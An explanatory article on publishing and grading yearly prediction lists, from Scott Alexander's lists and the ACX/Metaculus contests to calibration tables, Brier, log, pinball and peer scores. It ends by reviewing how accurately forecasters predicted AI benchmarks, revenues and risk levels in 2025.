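# Publishing and scoring yearly AI predictions

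## What is a yearly prediction list, and who publishes one?

A yearly prediction list is a set of statements about the coming year, each with a probability. The author publishes the list in winter and publicly marks which statements came true a year later. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, made the practice well known with a list for every year from 2014, first on the blog Slate Star Codex and later on its successor, Astral Codex Ten.

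Members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, held prediction threads for 2010 and 2011. The host of the next one, *New Year's Prediction Thread (2012)*, asked them to be fairly specific so that the results would not be too hard to judge. Journalists took up the habit too. In *A look back at my predictions for 2022* (2022), the columnist Matthew Yglesias writes that he likes to end each December with a list of probabilities for the next year and a review of the last one. Other writers have since applied the method to AI.

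### The parts of a prediction

*Grading My 2021 Predictions* reprints Alexander's list of 108 predictions for 2021 with their results. In the first, he gave an 80% chance that Joe Biden's approval rating "as per 538" would be greater than 50%. FiveThirtyEight, or 538, was a website that averaged opinion polls. Together with the list's general rules, this entry has everything a gradable prediction needs: a statement, a deadline, a probability, a source for determining whether it came true, and a public grading.

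The statement can be scored because it contains a threshold. If Alexander had written that Biden would be popular, he could have looked at a rating of 48% the following January and judged the prediction either right or wrong.

The deadline comes from a rule at the top of the list, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021) reproduced. Unless otherwise stated, each entry is about what will be true on or by 1 January 2022. Biden's rating was 54% when Alexander posted the list, so without a date the entry would already have been true.

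The 80% is Alexander's confidence in his prediction, but some readers mistook it for a forecast of the approval rating itself. He explained in the comments on the list that he was 80% sure the rating would be above 50%. Without a stated confidence, the entry would be a plain yes or no. Readers could not tell whether he was nearly certain or only leaning slightly, and he could not find out whether he tends to be overconfident.

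The entry is a prediction about 538's number, so it is clear which figure counts. Polls differ, and one commenter doubted that telephone polls with response rates near 1% measure anything at all, but the entry can be scored without settling that argument. Other entries on the same list did not name a source. Alexander gave a 30% chance to at least $250 million in damage from Black Lives Matter protests, and a reader objected that the answer would depend on who did the estimating and which protests they counted. Alexander replied that he would accept a trustworthy news source, and would use his own judgement if another source disagreed.

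Forecasters use "resolution" to mean deciding, by a stated source and date, whether a predicted event happened or what value a quantity took. The Biden entry resolved false with little dispute. Another entry gave 20% to "Google widely allows remote work, no questions asked". Alexander marked it true, but a manager at Google disagreed in the discussion under *Evaluating 2021 ACX Predictions*, a review of the same list by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The manager said that staff could work from home during the pandemic but would have to apply to do so afterwards, and that only about a fifth would get permission. Mowshowitz at first sided with Alexander, then decided that the entry was neither true nor false. The wording allowed both readings, and the entry named no source for deciding between them.

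Some entries never resolve. When Alexander graded the previous year's list in *2020 Predictions*, he threw out those that had turned out to be confusing or that depended on a condition that was never met, such as a prediction about page views for an essay he did not publish.

The other parts depend on the public grading, because an author loses nothing by getting a precise prediction wrong if nobody checks it. Alexander's list even included a prediction about the grading itself. He gave a 70% chance to posting his 2021 scores before 1 March 2022, and he did.

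### What calibration means

An event with an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five, so the Biden miss alone is not evidence of bad judgement. Judging a forecaster requires looking at all the predictions to which they gave about the same probability. Sam Marks, who later ran a contest based on Alexander's lists, defines a person as well calibrated if about 60% of the things they rate at 60% happen, about 70% of the things they rate at 70% happen, and so on. A forecaster is overconfident if only half of their 80% predictions come true, and underconfident if nearly all of them do.

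According to the podcast version of his 2021 list, Alexander did not claim expertise on the topics and wanted to calibrate his ability to tell how much he knew and how certain he was. He therefore tried to avoid doing research for the list or looking at prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. Copying a market price would have tested the traders' judgement instead of his own.

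### Alexander's lists

Alexander's list mixes public and private subjects because he uses it to test his own sense of certainty, and a housemate's plans work as well for that as an election. Only the first 32 entries for 2021 deal with politics, the economy, technology and Covid. The rest concern his friends and community, his medical practice, his blog and his private life. They include whether he would be engaged by the end of the year (60%), whether he would be playing in a Dungeons & Dragons campaign (70%), and how many patients the practice would have. The private entries are less useful to outsiders because Alexander redacted some of them and readers had to take his word for how those turned out. None of the readable entries was about progress in AI.

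Each grading came with a graph. The economist Bryan Caplan reproduced the graph for 2016 on Econlib (2017). He described it as plotting the probabilities Alexander had stated beforehand against how often the predictions came true, with a straight line showing perfect calibration.

Alexander did not always post or grade his lists "at the beginning of every year". He graded the 2019 list only in April 2020, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020), and apologised for being very late with the 2020 grading too. The 2021 list came out in late April, so it covered only eight months, and he already knew how the first four months of the year had gone.

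### How the list became a contest

Each year, Mowshowitz went through Alexander's new list and said which probabilities he would raise or lower. Another LessWrong user compared the two men's 2021 forecasts with each other and with market prices. Mowshowitz had an advantage in this comparison because he had seen Alexander's numbers before choosing his own.

Marks, then a mathematics graduate student at Harvard, and Eric Neyman, a graduate student at Columbia who studied ways of combining people's knowledge, proposed a fairer method for 2022, in which many people would answer the same questions under the same rules. They also wanted to measure more than calibration. Marks pointed out that someone who picks a team at random before every basketball game and gives it a 50% chance of winning will end the season almost perfectly calibrated without having given anyone useful information. That person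 lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. With a shared list, a single score can be used to compare people on both calibration and discrimination.

Alexander launched the contest in *Predictions For 2022*. Entrants answered the questions in the public part of his list and others he had adapted from Yglesias and from Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. They could spend at most five minutes researching each question and could not look at prediction markets. Leaving a question blank counted as agreeing with Alexander. The prize was a mention on the blog and a free subscription.

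According to *Who Predicted 2022*, Alexander's report on the outcome, 508 people took part and the organisers graded 71 questions. Resolving the questions again caused problems. Yglesias had marked his own prediction that Nancy Pelosi would announce plans to retire as true, but she had said only that she would step down as Democratic leader, so the prediction as written was false. The organisers had also ruled that no cabinet-level official resigned, overlooking the resignation of a science adviser who held that rank. A participant pointed out these errors after the prize emails had gone out. The organisers decided to honour the winners under either the original or the corrected resolutions, and seven people shared the top five places.

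Alexander made the contest official for 2023. He explained in *2023 Prediction Contest* that the yearly predictions had outgrown his blog, and he published 50 questions, hoping they would become a common standard for comparing forecasters and forecasting sites. Entrants could play in Blind Mode, under the old five-minute rule, or in Full Mode, where they could do unlimited research and see everybody's anonymised Blind Mode answers. Alexander's *Stage 2 of Prediction Contest* reports 3,295 entrants in Blind Mode, and *Who Predicted 2023?* reports 460 in Full Mode. Alexander still decided how every question resolved, according to the contest rules on Metaculus, a forecasting site that took part.

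Metaculus has hosted the contest since 2024, when it had 42 questions and $2,500 in prizes. In 2025 the prize pool rose to $10,000, and Alexander curated the questions. Readers suggested all the questions for the 2026 edition, which Alexander announced in *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, and Metaculus again offered $10,000. The rankings depend only on the forecasts standing on 17 January, when Metaculus took a snapshot, so entrants can't gain by waiting until events have happened. People may revise their forecasts for the rest of the year, but the revisions affect only the site's general leaderboards. Entrants may also build bots to compete alongside them.

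Alexander seems to have stopped publishing personal yearly lists after *Predictions For 2022*. He does not appear to have published a grading of its private entries, although he had given an 80% chance that he would post his scores by 1 February 2023. The public entries were graded in a sense, as questions in a contest where Alexander was one of 508 competitors. He entered again in 2023.

### Lists about AI

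Several people keep public records of AI predictions, though most leave out at least one part that Alexander used. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote a single list on 1 January 2018, covering self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human space travel, and has reviewed it every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025) is the seventh update. Brooks gives his predictions dates instead of probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months and marks each one a year later as a hit, a partial or a miss. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, counts up his own "high confidence" predictions in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*. Such a label shows which claims the author would stand behind, but it gives no expected success rate to check them against.

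Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, uses a format closer to Alexander's. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she graded a set of forecasts for 2025 and made new ones for 2026, with a deadline of 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December. When forecasting a quantity, she gives a median, the value she thinks is equally likely to be exceeded or not, and usually a range. Her median for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December's revenue multiplied by twelve) is $110 billion. She gives a one-in-five chance that it falls below $60 billion and the same chance that it exceeds $300 billion.

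The same post lists five tasks that AI will probably manage by the deadline and five that it probably will not, at about 80% confidence each. The first group includes organising a birthday party for some twenty children, and the second includes organising a wedding for 100 guests. These predictions are harder to resolve than one about a revenue figure. Where a direct test is impractical, Cotra plans to rely on the judgement of friends who know the systems well.

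Peter Wildeford is often mentioned alongside people who publish yearly lists, but his record is a series of entries in competitions where other people wrote the questions and decided the answers. He does not seem to have published a yearly list of AI predictions and graded it himself. Wildeford was co-chief executive of the research organisation Rethink Priorities at the time of the 2022 contest, and co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. According to his profile at the research programme MATS, he is now Head of Policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In *Open Thread 419*, Alexander congratulated him on winning the 2025 contest and recommended his blog, The Power Law, for its geopolitical analysis.

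### The AI Digest survey

One of those competitions is entirely about AI. AI Digest, a project of the US charity Sage, runs a yearly survey in which anyone can forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were answers to this survey, and Wildeford took part as well. That edition had eleven questions. Five were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI systems. Four were about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models under its Preparedness Framework. The last two covered revenue and public concern. The research group Epoch AI lists the starting values that forecasters had in front of them:

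| Subject | What people forecast | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems | Best score (1 = a strong human solution) | 0.60 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | Best score | 55% |
| Cybench: professional security competitions | Best score | 35% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | Best score | 24.5% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | Best score | 2% |
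| Cybersecurity risk | Chance of a rise to "medium" | Low |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Chance of a rise to "high" | Medium |
| Persuasion risk | Chance of a rise to "high" | Medium |
| Model autonomy risk | Chance of a rise to "medium" | Low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Amount in dollars | $4.7 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | Percentage | About 0.4% |

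About half of the questions concern skills useful for AI research because, according to Epoch AI, the survey helps to track a worldview in which AI systems automate AI research and capabilities then surge. Most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They were not a representative sample of experts or of the public.

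Two problems arose even though each question had a named source. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the question about it could not be resolved. OpenAI also announced its o3 model while the survey was still open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The organisers therefore ranked people who answered before the announcement separately from those who answered after it, in addition to ranking everyone together.

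The 2026 edition closed on 25 January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped create it, says it included questions on benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and "uplift", meaning how much AI adds to what people can do. Participants could answer as many questions as they liked.

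## How is a list graded at the end of the year?

Once the predictions have resolved, each has a probability and an outcome. Several methods can turn these into a grade, and the best forecaster under one method may not be the best under another. Three invented forecasters, A, B and C, help compare the methods. All three predict the same ten events, five of which happen. A gives every event 50%. B gives 80% to five events, four of which happen, and 20% to the other five, one of which happens. C gives 95% where B gives 80%, and 5% where B gives 20%.

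### Counting hits

The simplest method is to count a forecast as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. B and C both get eight out of ten. A gets no grade, because 50% is on neither side.

This count doesn't reflect how confident the forecasters were. C was almost certain about two events and got them wrong, yet C ties with B. Someone who leaned the same way on every event, but only at 51% or 49%, would also have scored eight out of ten.

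Hit counts also depend heavily on which questions are on the list. In a tournament for forecasting bots that Metaculus ran in the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no", so anyone who answered "no" every time would have got 80% of them right.

The State of AI Report (2026) publishes no probabilities, so its predictions have to be graded by counting hits. It acknowledges that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing", and it favors predictions of specific events that are unlikely to begin with. It calls a prediction a partial if it was right in direction but failed a specific condition. Of the ten predictions in the 2025 edition, two were hits and five were partials, so the success rate is 20% if only full hits count and 45% if partials earn half credit.

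### Building a calibration table

A calibration table makes use of the stated probabilities. Scott Alexander's grading of his 2021 list on Astral Codex Ten shows the steps.

He began by turning every forecast below 50% into a forecast of the opposite. For example, he had given a 5% chance that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, would be recalled, and he graded this as a 95% prediction that Newsom would not be. The two statements make the same claim, so nothing is lost. He then grouped the predictions by probability and counted how many in each group were right:

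| Stated probability | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 6 | 54% |
| 60% | 11 | 11 | 50% |
| 70% | 20 | 6 | 77% |
| 80% | 20 | 3 | 87% |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 95% and 99% | 8 | 0 | 100% |

The last step is to compare the first and last columns. Alexander looks underconfident in the 70% and 80% rows and overconfident in the 60% row. Some of the mismatch is due to luck, since the groups are small.

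Alexander used only a few round percentages, which made grouping easy. Forecasters who also use numbers like 24% need wider groups. One reader of Astral Codex Ten planned to use groups ten points wide and add up the probabilities in each. For example, three predictions at 20%, four at 24% and five at 30% add up to 306%, so about three of the twelve events should happen.

### The dispute over 50% predictions

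Alexander says his readers argue every year about whether the 50% row means anything. His 2021 list gave a 50% chance that GameStop's share price would still be above $100 at the end of the year. He could have written the same forecast as a 50% chance that it would not be, and it would have been graded wrong instead of right.

Wording affects the score only in the 50% row. A 20% chance that something happens and an 80% chance that it doesn't both go in the 80% row, but at 50% there is no such rule for choosing between a statement and its opposite. If Alexander had worded his six wrong predictions the other way round, he would have scored 13 out of 13 with the same beliefs.

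One commenter on Astral Codex Ten concluded that Alexander could learn nothing from the row for 50% predictions. Even if only 30% of them came true, he would not know whether to raise or lower the next one. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that people lean towards one side when they write a statement down, even if they call it 50%. If 70% of such statements came true, the author would know to trust that leaning more.

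The second argument works only if the author words predictions consistently, for example by always stating the outcome most people would think less likely. Suppose someone gives a named basketball team a 50% chance of winning next year's NBA championship. The league has 30 teams, so for most of them this would be a bold claim, and an author who was right about half of such claims would clearly know something. Without a consistent rule for wording, the 50% row is not evidence about calibration. The individual forecasts can still be informative, and the scoring methods described below can grade them regardless of wording.

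### Why calibration is not enough

Marks and Neyman describe a basketball fan who gives every game 50% and would beat even FiveThirtyEight's forecasting model if they were scored only on calibration. Forecaster A is like that fan. A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's forecasts help to predict which events will happen.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. A reader of Astral Codex Ten imagined someone who gives a 70% chance to each of three statements: aliens will not invade Earth next year, the football club in last place will not win the German league, and Bitcoin will cost more than $10 million. If only the first two come true, 67% of the 70% predictions were right, which looks like good calibration even though the first two statements were almost certain and the third almost impossible.

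### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule avoids these problems by grading each forecast separately and then averaging the results. The two most common rules are:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Log score = (1/N) × Σ ln(q)

Here N is the number of events, and Σ means the sum over all of them. The forecaster gives each event a probability p, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In the second formula, q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it equals p for events that happened and 1 − p for those that didn't. The logarithm is natural. A perfect forecaster scores 0 under both rules. Worse forecasts get higher Brier scores and more negative log scores.

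All ten of A's forecasts are 0.5 away from the outcome, so the average squared gap is 0.5² = 0.25. B has eight gaps of 0.2 and two of 0.8, so the average is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. C has eight gaps of 0.05 and two of 0.95, so the average is (8 × 0.0025 + 2 × 0.9025) / 10 = 0.1825. Log scores are averaged the same way. For example, B's is (8 × ln 0.8 + 2 × ln 0.2) / 10 = −0.500.

| | A | B | C |
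|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | none possible | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.1825 |
| Log score | −0.693 | −0.500 | −0.640 |

B does best under both rules. C is overconfident but still beats A, because C's forecasts at least separate likely events from unlikely ones.

Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the Brier score to a 1950 paper by Brier and the logarithmic score to a 1952 paper by Good. Published scores are comparable only if they follow the same convention. Gneiting and Raftery's version of the Brier score adds the squared gap between forecast and outcome for the event not happening, which doubles every figure, and reverses the sign so that higher is better.

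### Why both rules reward honesty

Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. Some reasonable-looking rules are not. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule under which the score is simply the probability given to what happened, so higher is better. Someone who knows that a fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six can expect a score of 0.72 by saying 17% but 0.80 by saying 5%, so this rule rewards exaggeration. Under the log score, the same person can expect −0.45 by saying 17% and −0.54 by saying 5%, so the honest forecast scores better on average.

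A little algebra shows why this holds for the Brier score in general. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability b but says p. The Brier score they should expect is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = b(1 − b) + (p − b)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right. The second is the penalty for stating a probability other than b, and it is zero only if p equals b. The expected log score is b ln(p) + (1 − b) ln(1 − p), which is highest when p equals b.

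The formula also shows that small errors are cheap. A forecast that is ten points off adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score.

The argument assumes that forecasters want the best expected score, but a prize for first place can change that. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football forecasting tournaments in the mathematics department at the University of York. Players who are slightly behind near the end can gain by making extreme forecasts and hoping to be lucky. MacKay, who was leading the 2010 tournament, switched to more cautious probabilities for the last few games. These probabilities turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers' odds, which the player in second place had been copying all along. If everyone has to submit all their forecasts in advance, nobody can react to the standings.

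### Where the two rules differ

The log score penalizes confident errors much more severely than the Brier score does. As Metaculus points out, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. If the event doesn't happen, the same move raises the Brier score only from 0.980 to 0.998. Someone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets a log score of minus infinity. Metaculus prevents this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

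The two rules can therefore rank people differently. If C had said 99% and 1%, C's Brier score would have been 0.196, still better than A's 0.25, but C's log score would have been −0.929, worse than A's −0.693.

The log score also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, according to the documentation of scoringutils, a software package for grading forecasts. C said 95% and 5% where 80% and 20% would have been right. If C had erred by the same amount in the other direction, saying 65% and 35%, the Brier score would still have been 0.1825, but the log score would have improved from −0.640 to −0.555.

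The better rule depends on the purpose. Metaculus uses log scores because it wants to forecast rare events with serious consequences, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters. The Brier score penalizes a single bad miss less and is easier to split into components.

The choice of scoring method can affect the ranking, so it matters who makes it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project chose the method for the 2025 AI Digest survey and was in charge of resolving its questions, so he kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard.

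### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score can be bad because the forecaster was badly calibrated, because the forecasts didn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, or because the questions were hard. MacKay shows how to separate the three:

Brier score = difficulty − discrimination + miscalibration

To calculate them, group the forecasts by stated probability, as in a calibration table.

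- **Difficulty** is f(1 − f), where f is the share of all the events that happened. Five of the ten events happened, so it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for all three forecasters.
- **Discrimination** is the average squared gap between the share that happened in each group and the share that happened overall. In B's two groups, 80% and 20% of the events happened, and each figure is 0.3 away from 0.5. The result is 0.3² = 0.09.
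- **Miscalibration** is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share that happened in each group. It is zero for B. C said 95% and 5% where the shares were 80% and 20%, so it is 0.15² = 0.0225.

Both averages count every forecast once, so larger groups weigh more. MacKay calls discrimination "resolution", which here does not mean deciding how a question turned out.

| | A | B | C |
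|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.1825 |

C knew as much as B about which events were more likely and lost points only by being too sure. C can correct this by moving every forecast closer to 50%, but A cannot improve without learning more about the events.

The difficulty term is a crude measure of difficulty because it depends only on the share of events that happened. For daily rain forecasts, it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in a place where it rains on one day in ten, and 0.25 where it rains on half of all days. It would also be 0.25 for a list on which half the statements are that the sun will rise tomorrow and half are that it won't, although anyone could get every answer right.

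### Grading forecasts of quantities

Many AI predictions are about quantities, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue. For these, a forecaster can give an interval and the probability that it will contain the answer. If someone gives many 80% intervals, about 80% of them should contain the correct value.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* applies this check to the AI Digest survey, where respondents could add 80% intervals to their forecasts. The answer fell inside 87.0% of the intervals for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, but only 57.7% of those for AI companies' revenue. Each figure covers many people's forecasts on a single question, so one surprising result can make most of them miss. The same check across many questions would be better evidence of any one person's calibration.

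Like calibration for yes-or-no events, this check is not enough on its own. Someone could give very wide intervals on four questions and a very narrow one on the fifth, and be right 80% of the time. A good score must also reward narrow intervals, as the interval score that Gneiting and Raftery propose does. For an 80% interval, the penalty is the interval's width plus ten times the distance by which the answer falls outside it.

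Gneiting and Raftery tested the score on three methods of making 95% intervals, with 100,000 simulated forecasts each. Each method's intervals contained the answer about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest intervals on average did not get the best score, because its intervals shrank to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain.

Other forecasters give quantiles, as Ajeya Cotra does on Planned Obsolescence with her 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles. The 80th percentile is the value that she thinks the outcome has an 80% chance of falling below. The usual way to grade a quantile is the pinball loss, where lower is better. If the quantile is at level t (0.8 for the 80th percentile), the forecast is r and the outcome is x, the loss is:

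t × (x − r) if the outcome is above the forecast

(1 − t) × (r − x) if the outcome is below it

Suppose two people forecast a company's revenue in millions of dollars. One gives 40, 50 and 80 as the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles. The other is more confident and gives 45, 50 and 55. If revenue turns out to be 70, their losses are:

| Percentile | Wide forecast | Loss | Narrow forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
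| 20th | 40 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | 45 | 0.2 × 25 = 5 |
| 50th | 50 | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 50 | 0.5 × 20 = 10 |
| 80th | 80 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 55 | 0.8 × 15 = 12 |
| Average | | 6 | | 9 |

The wide forecast scores better, even though both people had the same median. A narrow forecast scores better when the confidence is justified. If revenue had been 52, the average loss would have been 1 for the narrow forecast and 3 for the wide one.

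The pinball loss is proper too. At the 80th percentile, each dollar by which the outcome exceeds the forecast adds four times as much to the loss as each dollar by which it falls short. Raising the forecast slightly therefore lowers the expected loss as long as the outcome has more than a 20% chance of being higher, so the expected loss is lowest at the true 80th percentile.

Pinball losses come in the units of the question, so a grader can't add a loss in billions of dollars to one in percentage points. Metaculus avoids this problem by asking for a full probability curve and using a version of the log score. The log score is the logarithm of the curve's height at the actual outcome, so forecasters score higher when they put more probability near that outcome.

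### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

None of the scores so far accounts for how hard the questions were. According to the forecasting blog Entropic Thoughts, the combined forecast of all entrants in the 2025 ACX contest had a Brier score of 0.17. In a contest run by Vox the same year, the combined forecast scored about 0.07, because many of the questions were much easier. Someone who scored 0.12 in the Vox contest would have a better score than the ACX combined forecast, but a worse one than the Vox combined forecast on the same questions.

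The remedy is to subtract other people's scores on the same questions. Metaculus does this with its peer score, which is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. If A, B and C were the only entrants, B's log score would be 0.193 better than A's and 0.140 better than C's, so B's average peer score would be +16.6. C would get −4.3 and A −12.3. Peer scores on a question always add to zero, because any points one forecaster gains in a comparison are lost by the other.

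Suppose an event happens after almost everyone gave it a 10% chance and one person gave it 20%. That person's Brier score is 0.64, which looks terrible, but their peer score is +69 because they gave the outcome twice the probability that almost everyone else did. On an easy question where everyone says 99% and is right, nobody gains any peer score. The peer score uses the other forecasts to measure how hard each question was, which a grader can't work out from the outcomes alone.

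The timing of forecasts also matters, because a question about December is easier to answer in November than in January. Metaculus normally averages the peer score over the whole time a question is open and counts the period before a person's first forecast as zero. It also calculates a "spot" peer score, which compares the forecasts standing at a single moment.

Peer scores also have a drawback, because they depend on who else takes part. The same forecasts would score higher against beginners than against experts. Metaculus warns that a good score in its bot tournament does not mean the same as a good score on the main site.

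They also require people to answer the same questions. ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human forecasters, tries to avoid this requirement by adjusting Brier scores for the estimated difficulty of different question sets. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, several experienced forecasters object that the human results come from 2024 while the AI systems now answer entirely different questions, so every adjustment makes the comparison less certain.

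## How accurate have the forecasts been?

The best evidence on the accuracy of AI forecasts comes from the 2025 AI Digest survey and from Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026. Scott Alexander and Peter Wildeford have the best-known records in this field, but neither record has much to do with AI. Alexander's gradings show how often his predictions came true at each level of confidence, while Wildeford's contest results compare him with other people who forecast the same questions.

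### Alexander's calibration

A reader's comment on Econlib quotes Alexander's results for 2016, and Alexander published those for 2020 and 2021 on Astral Codex Ten. Together the three gradings cover 285 predictions. The table shows how many were right at each level:

| Stated probability | 2016 | 2020 | 2021 | All three years | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 13 | 17 of 35 | 49% |
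| 60% | 12 of 21 | 8 of 16 | 11 of 22 | 31 of 59 | 53% |
| 70% | 13 of 16 | 15 of 21 | 20 of 26 | 48 of 63 | 76% |
| 80% | 13 of 16 | 14 of 22 | 20 of 23 | 47 of 61 | 77% |
| 90% | 16 of 17 | 16 of 19 | 10 of 11 | 42 of 47 | 89% |
| 95% and 99% | 12 of 12 | not listed | 8 of 8 | 20 of 20 | 100% |

Alexander was underconfident in some years and overconfident in others. In 2016 he was underconfident at 70% and above. In 2020 he was overconfident at almost every level, for the first time since he began in 2014. Only 64% of his 80% predictions came true that year. In 2021 he was slightly underconfident again, except at 60%.

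Over the three years these errors nearly cancel out. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have got about 171 of the 230 predictions between 60% and 90% right, and Alexander got 168. He was weakest at 60%, where he fell short every year and got only slightly more than half right. That could still be bad luck, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do this badly on 59 such predictions about one time in seven.

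Alexander traced most of his 2020 mistakes to two events. The Covid lockdowns lasted much longer than he expected. In April he had given a 90% chance that he would be working away from home again by the end of the year, and a 95% chance that quarantine would have lifted enough to restart his regular Dungeons & Dragons game. He also failed to foresee a dispute with the New York Times, during which he took his blog offline. Because a single surprise can make many predictions wrong, the list was a less thorough test than the same number of unrelated predictions would have been.

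He wondered whether this excused the result. Someone who allows for an occasional very strange year should look slightly underconfident in normal years and clearly overconfident in strange ones. He estimated that he was 4% underconfident in 2019 and about 10% overconfident in 2020. The pooled figures fit this explanation, but they include only one strange year.

He also learned from the grading that he had overestimated how likely his friends' relationships were to last, though not his own, and that he was bad at predicting what he would buy.

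Others can still outperform a well-calibrated forecaster. When a LessWrong user compared forecasts for 2021, Zvi Mowshowitz beat Alexander, and market prices beat both. Alexander was untroubled, writing on Astral Codex Ten that nobody should be able to beat the market consistently.

### Wildeford's rankings

Wildeford placed 20th, 12th and 12th in earlier ACX contests and then came first of 2,975 entrants in the 2025 edition, as Alexander announced on Astral Codex Ten. The four results together are better evidence of skill than the win alone, which could be luck, because the same person would seldom finish near the top four times by chance. Two bots finished 9th and 11th in 2025.

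Most questions in these contests are not about AI. On AI questions alone, Wildeford came 14th of 421 (top 4%) in the 2025 AI Digest survey.

One of his dated AI forecasts can be checked exactly. In October 2025 he expected METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to find a time horizon of two to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures this. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, so it measures the difficulty of the work rather than how long the model spends on it.

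METR estimated Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 1 hour 53 minutes, seven minutes below Wildeford's range, so the forecast was narrowly wrong. However, METR (2026), a note on the limitations of time horizons, puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, so the model's true horizon could easily have been within the range. Wildeford seems to have expected Sonnet 4.5 to roughly match or beat OpenAI's earlier GPT-5, but METR's estimate for GPT-5 was slightly higher, at 2 hours 17 minutes.

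### The 2025 AI survey

The survey tested many people's AI forecasts at once. Most respondents were early in their careers, and four in five of those with experience in AI had no more than five years of it. Nine in ten respondents thought that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2040, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

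Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybersecurity risk rises to "medium" | 60% chance | Yes |
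| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises to "high" | 30% chance | Yes |
| Persuasion risk rises to "high" | 40% chance | Unresolved: category removed |
| Model autonomy risk rises to "medium" | 65% chance | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

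**Benchmarks.** The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. But the RE-Bench result may be too low. It comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculates as the theoretical maximum.

The FrontierMath question was easier for forecasters who answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model. They had to predict a rise of only about 17 points, compared with about 39 for those who answered earlier.

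The same model raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. The organisers took several weeks to update the reference figures, so some respondents were still working from 55%. That should have lowered their forecasts, but the median was seven points too high. Respondents argued that AI companies train hard for this benchmark and that scores usually climb fast once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is puzzled that scores did not get closer to 90%. Faulty questions do not seem to explain the gap, because 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one model at some point.

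Respondents underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. A few dozen people explained their forecasts, and their comments suggest two reasons. Some stressed how hard the benchmark was instead of extending the trend in its scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, since a model that does well at security competitions might also be good at cyberattacks. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but later corrected the result to 72.6%, nearly 13 points above the median forecast.

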